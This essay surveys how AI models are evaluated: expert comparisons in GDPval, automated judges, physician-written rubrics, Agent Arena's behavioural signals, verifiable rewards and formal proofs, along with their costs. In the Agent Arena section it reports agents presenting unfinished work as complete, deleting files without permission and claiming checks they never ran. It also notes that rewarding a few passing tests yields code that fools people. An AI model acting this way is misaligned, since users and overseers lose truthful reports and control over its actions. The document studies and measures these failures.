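A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The experts judged the model's work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3% of their ratings, and unfit for use in about another 26%. Most often, they found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of ratings, the new expert preferred the model's version. A company thinking of using a model for medical notes would need to know about the catastrophic failures, which a rise in the overall win rate could hide.

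The tasks also came with fuller instructions than most real work does. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Comparing finished files also can't show how well a model would handle a client who changes their mind halfway through.

### The case against human evaluation

Sceptics can point to four problems:

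1. Human judgement is slow and expensive.
2. Automated stand-ins already predict people's verdicts.
3. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, produce more work than anyone can read.
4. Models are beginning to do work that few people are competent to judge.

GDPval shows how expensive expert grading can be. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. At just over an hour each, that is about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A developer could get the grading done within a week by hiring a hundred graders. It could afford this for a major release, but hardly for every version saved during training. The expense limits how often developers can use expert judgement, but it doesn't make that judgement less trustworthy.

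Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These figures give half credit when one grader chooses a winner and the other calls a tie.

The difference between the automated grader and a second expert is larger than it looks, because some agreement happens by chance. If there were no ties and every grader preferred the human's work 60% of the time, two graders choosing at random at that rate would agree on 52% of comparisons. The automated grader would then be 14 points above chance, and a second expert would be 19 points above. The automated grader also agreed less often with people about the work of strong OpenAI models, possibly because it favours answers from its own family of models. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader had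 trouble with them. They recommend expert comparison and say the automated grader is not a full substitute.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, still used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge GDPval tasks throughout its main analysis. The judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 55% to 84%. The 72% also isn't comparable to the 71% for GDPval's experts, because *Joules-to-GDP* counted a tie as a win for the model being judged.

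Stand-ins such as Arena's AutoEval can reduce the number of votes needed, but they still depend on new votes to stay accurate.

### People write the standard and models apply it

Rubrics are a compromise between human and automated evaluation. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench once, and a model can apply them to any number of answers.

For the paracetamol question, a pharmacist might give 6 points for the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours, 3 for the four-hour gap and 1 for clear wording. The plain answer would score 10 out of 10, and the polished one, which leaves out the limit, would score 4. If all three criteria were worth the same, the polished answer would score 67%, even though following it could damage someone's liver. The pharmacist's judgement about what matters most therefore affects every later score.

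A rubric can also separate presentation from substance. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects built by industry experts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rating for presentation, but Claude Fable 5 came first overall, mainly because it scored 56% on the rubric, compared with Sol's 42%. A single vote on each project could have hidden this difference.

The choice of judge can still matter. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reports length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 62.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. Models can favour answers from their own family, so a 1.3-point lead under an OpenAI judge is weak evidence that Astra is better. Physicians could check the result by grading a sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

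Rubrics apply human judgement to more answers, but they also repeat its oversights. In earlier experiments, rubrics often missed planted medical errors, and training on rubric scores could make answers more complete but less accurate. People therefore still need to read some of the answers.

### Agents and the end of the side-by-side vote

Side-by-side voting works when a person can read both answers. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer jobs such as building a website or analysing a company's accounts. During one week, about 32% of sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input to the model. As ordinary prose, that would be about 96,000 words and take more than six hours to read. Few users would read that much once, and comparing two agents would mean reading about twice as much.

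Arena therefore assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. It began with five signals:

| Signal | What counts as a good result | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on a task is "approve" | The user |
| Praise and complaint | The user praises the work more often than they complain | The user |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | The user |
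| Bash recovery | The agent quickly gets past a failed computer command | The computer |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | The computer |

For each signal, Arena estimates

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models

The second average usually gives each model equal weight. If users approve 68% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 60%, the model's effect is 8 percentage points. Because models are assigned to users at random, a model can't look good merely because its users brought it easier tasks. Arena then averages the effects for the five signals to produce the ranking.

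Three of the five signals depend on users, so Agent Arena is still partly human evaluation. Arena learns from how people react during their own work, so they no longer have to compare two answers, and it can evaluate tasks that would be impractical to vote on. But users may approve work they haven't checked. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". An agent that bluffs well could earn more approval than one that admits it has left something out. A developer that trained agents to earn praise and approval could repeat OpenAI's mistake with the thumbs-up button.

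Some of these failures leave evidence in the record of the agent's actions. In October, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is complete. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. A user looking only at the finished website would probably not notice that a check had been skipped.

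Signals taken from records need careful design too. Arena's first measure of steerability covered only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. According to Arena, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena corrected this in September by scoring every turn it could judge. In October, it replaced bash recovery, which had left out sessions without errors, with a count of failures per command, and it revised its definitions again in November. The ranking still depends on human judgement, even though the signals are collected automatically, because Arena's staff had to decide what the signals should reward.

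Votes remain useful for results that people can take in at a glance. Since October, Agent Mode users have also been able to choose between two images, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*.

### Judging work beyond the judge's competence

People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Developers use the same idea to train models with verifiable rewards:

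1. They give the model a problem that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a piece of code with tests.
2. The model makes several attempts.
3. The program rewards the attempts that pass.
4. Training makes attempts like those more likely.

Nobody has to read the attempts, so the model can become better than the people who set up the training. In some widely used versions of the method, the model learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all pass or all fail, because they all get the same score. The method also depends on the check, and a model can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues showed that rewarding code for passing only a couple of tests can produce programs that fool people.

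Formal verification is a much stricter check. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean so that a computer can verify every step, and an elegant or confident style can't help the proof pass. An internal version of GPT-5.5 found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before a certain pattern has to appear in it. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. OpenAI says the proof was later verified in Lean.

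People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician claims and decide whether the result is interesting. Lean also can't check a proof that nobody has formalised. Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. OpenAI published the proof and its verification materials, but only a specialist could judge from them whether the argument holds.

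Most professional work can't be checked automatically. No program can determine whether a company's five-year plan is sound, and by the time the results are in, the company may have failed. The best substitutes are to break the plan into claims that people can check, give experts more time, and compare earlier advice with what happened. These methods help, but they can miss flaws in how the parts of the plan fit together.

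GDPval gives ambiguous evidence about how close models are to producing work that professionals can't judge reliably. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed with one another most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. Experts may disagree more about stronger models because they are missing errors, or because the model's work and the human's are about equally good. Researchers could test whether experts miss errors by planting serious mistakes in the files and counting how many they notice.

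### Which method people use most

Automated methods are almost certainly used far more often than human judges. In the review by Bean and colleagues, far more benchmarks used exact matching than human ratings. The review probably understates the difference because it counts benchmarks rather than how often each is run, and a developer can run an automated benchmark thousands of times.

Even Arena relies heavily on automated verdicts. Agent Mode ran about 936,000 bash commands in one week, and since October a model judge has determined which commands failed because of the agent. If it judges every command, it produces nearly a million verdicts a week for this signal alone at that level of use, compared with an average of about 49,000 human votes a week for the text ranking since its launch.

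Human evaluation would have a better claim to be the most used method if a new review found human ratings in most recent benchmarks and if developers started using people to judge the many versions they test during training. The second currently looks unlikely because of the cost.

### Which verdict people trust

Human judgement is most authoritative on whether people find an answer useful or pleasant. Arena uses AutoEval scores while it waits for human votes, and OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early partners before it released GPT-5.5. Lean checks a formal proof more reliably than a mathematician who reads it quickly. Companies use both human and automated evaluation for safety. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined large-scale automated tests with red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

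Experts' authority would weaken if a model judge disagreed with them on many cases and later evidence usually showed that the judge was right. Researchers could test this with medical diagnoses that a laboratory result confirms or rules out. Evidence could hardly show that a model judge was right and readers were wrong about whether they enjoyed a story, because the readers' enjoyment is what the researchers want to measure.

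### Which signal trains the models

Human judgement is one of several sources of reward in training. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code. For open-ended answers, developers still use human votes and human-written rubrics, although a reward model or model judge usually scores the answers.

Arena trained image models on 5 million votes together with rubric rewards, and reports that one of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place in its live ranking. The result shows that votes can still improve a model's appeal to voters, but not how much they added beyond the rubric rewards or whether language models would benefit in the same way.

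Developers rarely publish how much each reward contributes to training, so outsiders can't tell which contributes most. A useful experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with human votes and human-written rubrics and one without either. If readers liked both models' answers equally in a blind comparison, human judgement would look much less necessary in training.

### Where the money goes

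Demand for human evaluation has grown quickly. Arena's paid service passed an annualised run rate of $30 million in December 2025 and reached $100 million in June 2026. A run rate scales a short period's revenue up to a year, so the later figure is equivalent to about $8.3 million a month. Constantin reports that the revenue depends on usage and isn't recurring, so it could fall quickly if developers ran fewer tests.

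In June, Arena also claimed more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Constantin puts the number of submitted comparisons at more than 10 million, and the text ranking used 9.2 million votes in November. The 82 million may include votes on images and video, or votes that Arena doesn't use in its rankings, so it isn't a good measure of the amount of evidence about language models.

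Arena doesn't pay its voters, but experts are expensive. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI developers, charges $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade answers. At those prices, the 2,000 hours needed to test one model on GDPval would cost $120,000 to $400,000.

Expert judgement is therefore very likely the most expensive kind of evaluation per verdict. We don't know whether developers also spend the most on it in total, because they don't publish what they spend on computing for automated tests, and long tests of agents can be expensive too. Detailed spending accounts from a few large developers would answer the question. If Arena's customers began buying more automated scores and fewer votes, that would be an early sign of a shift away from human judgement.
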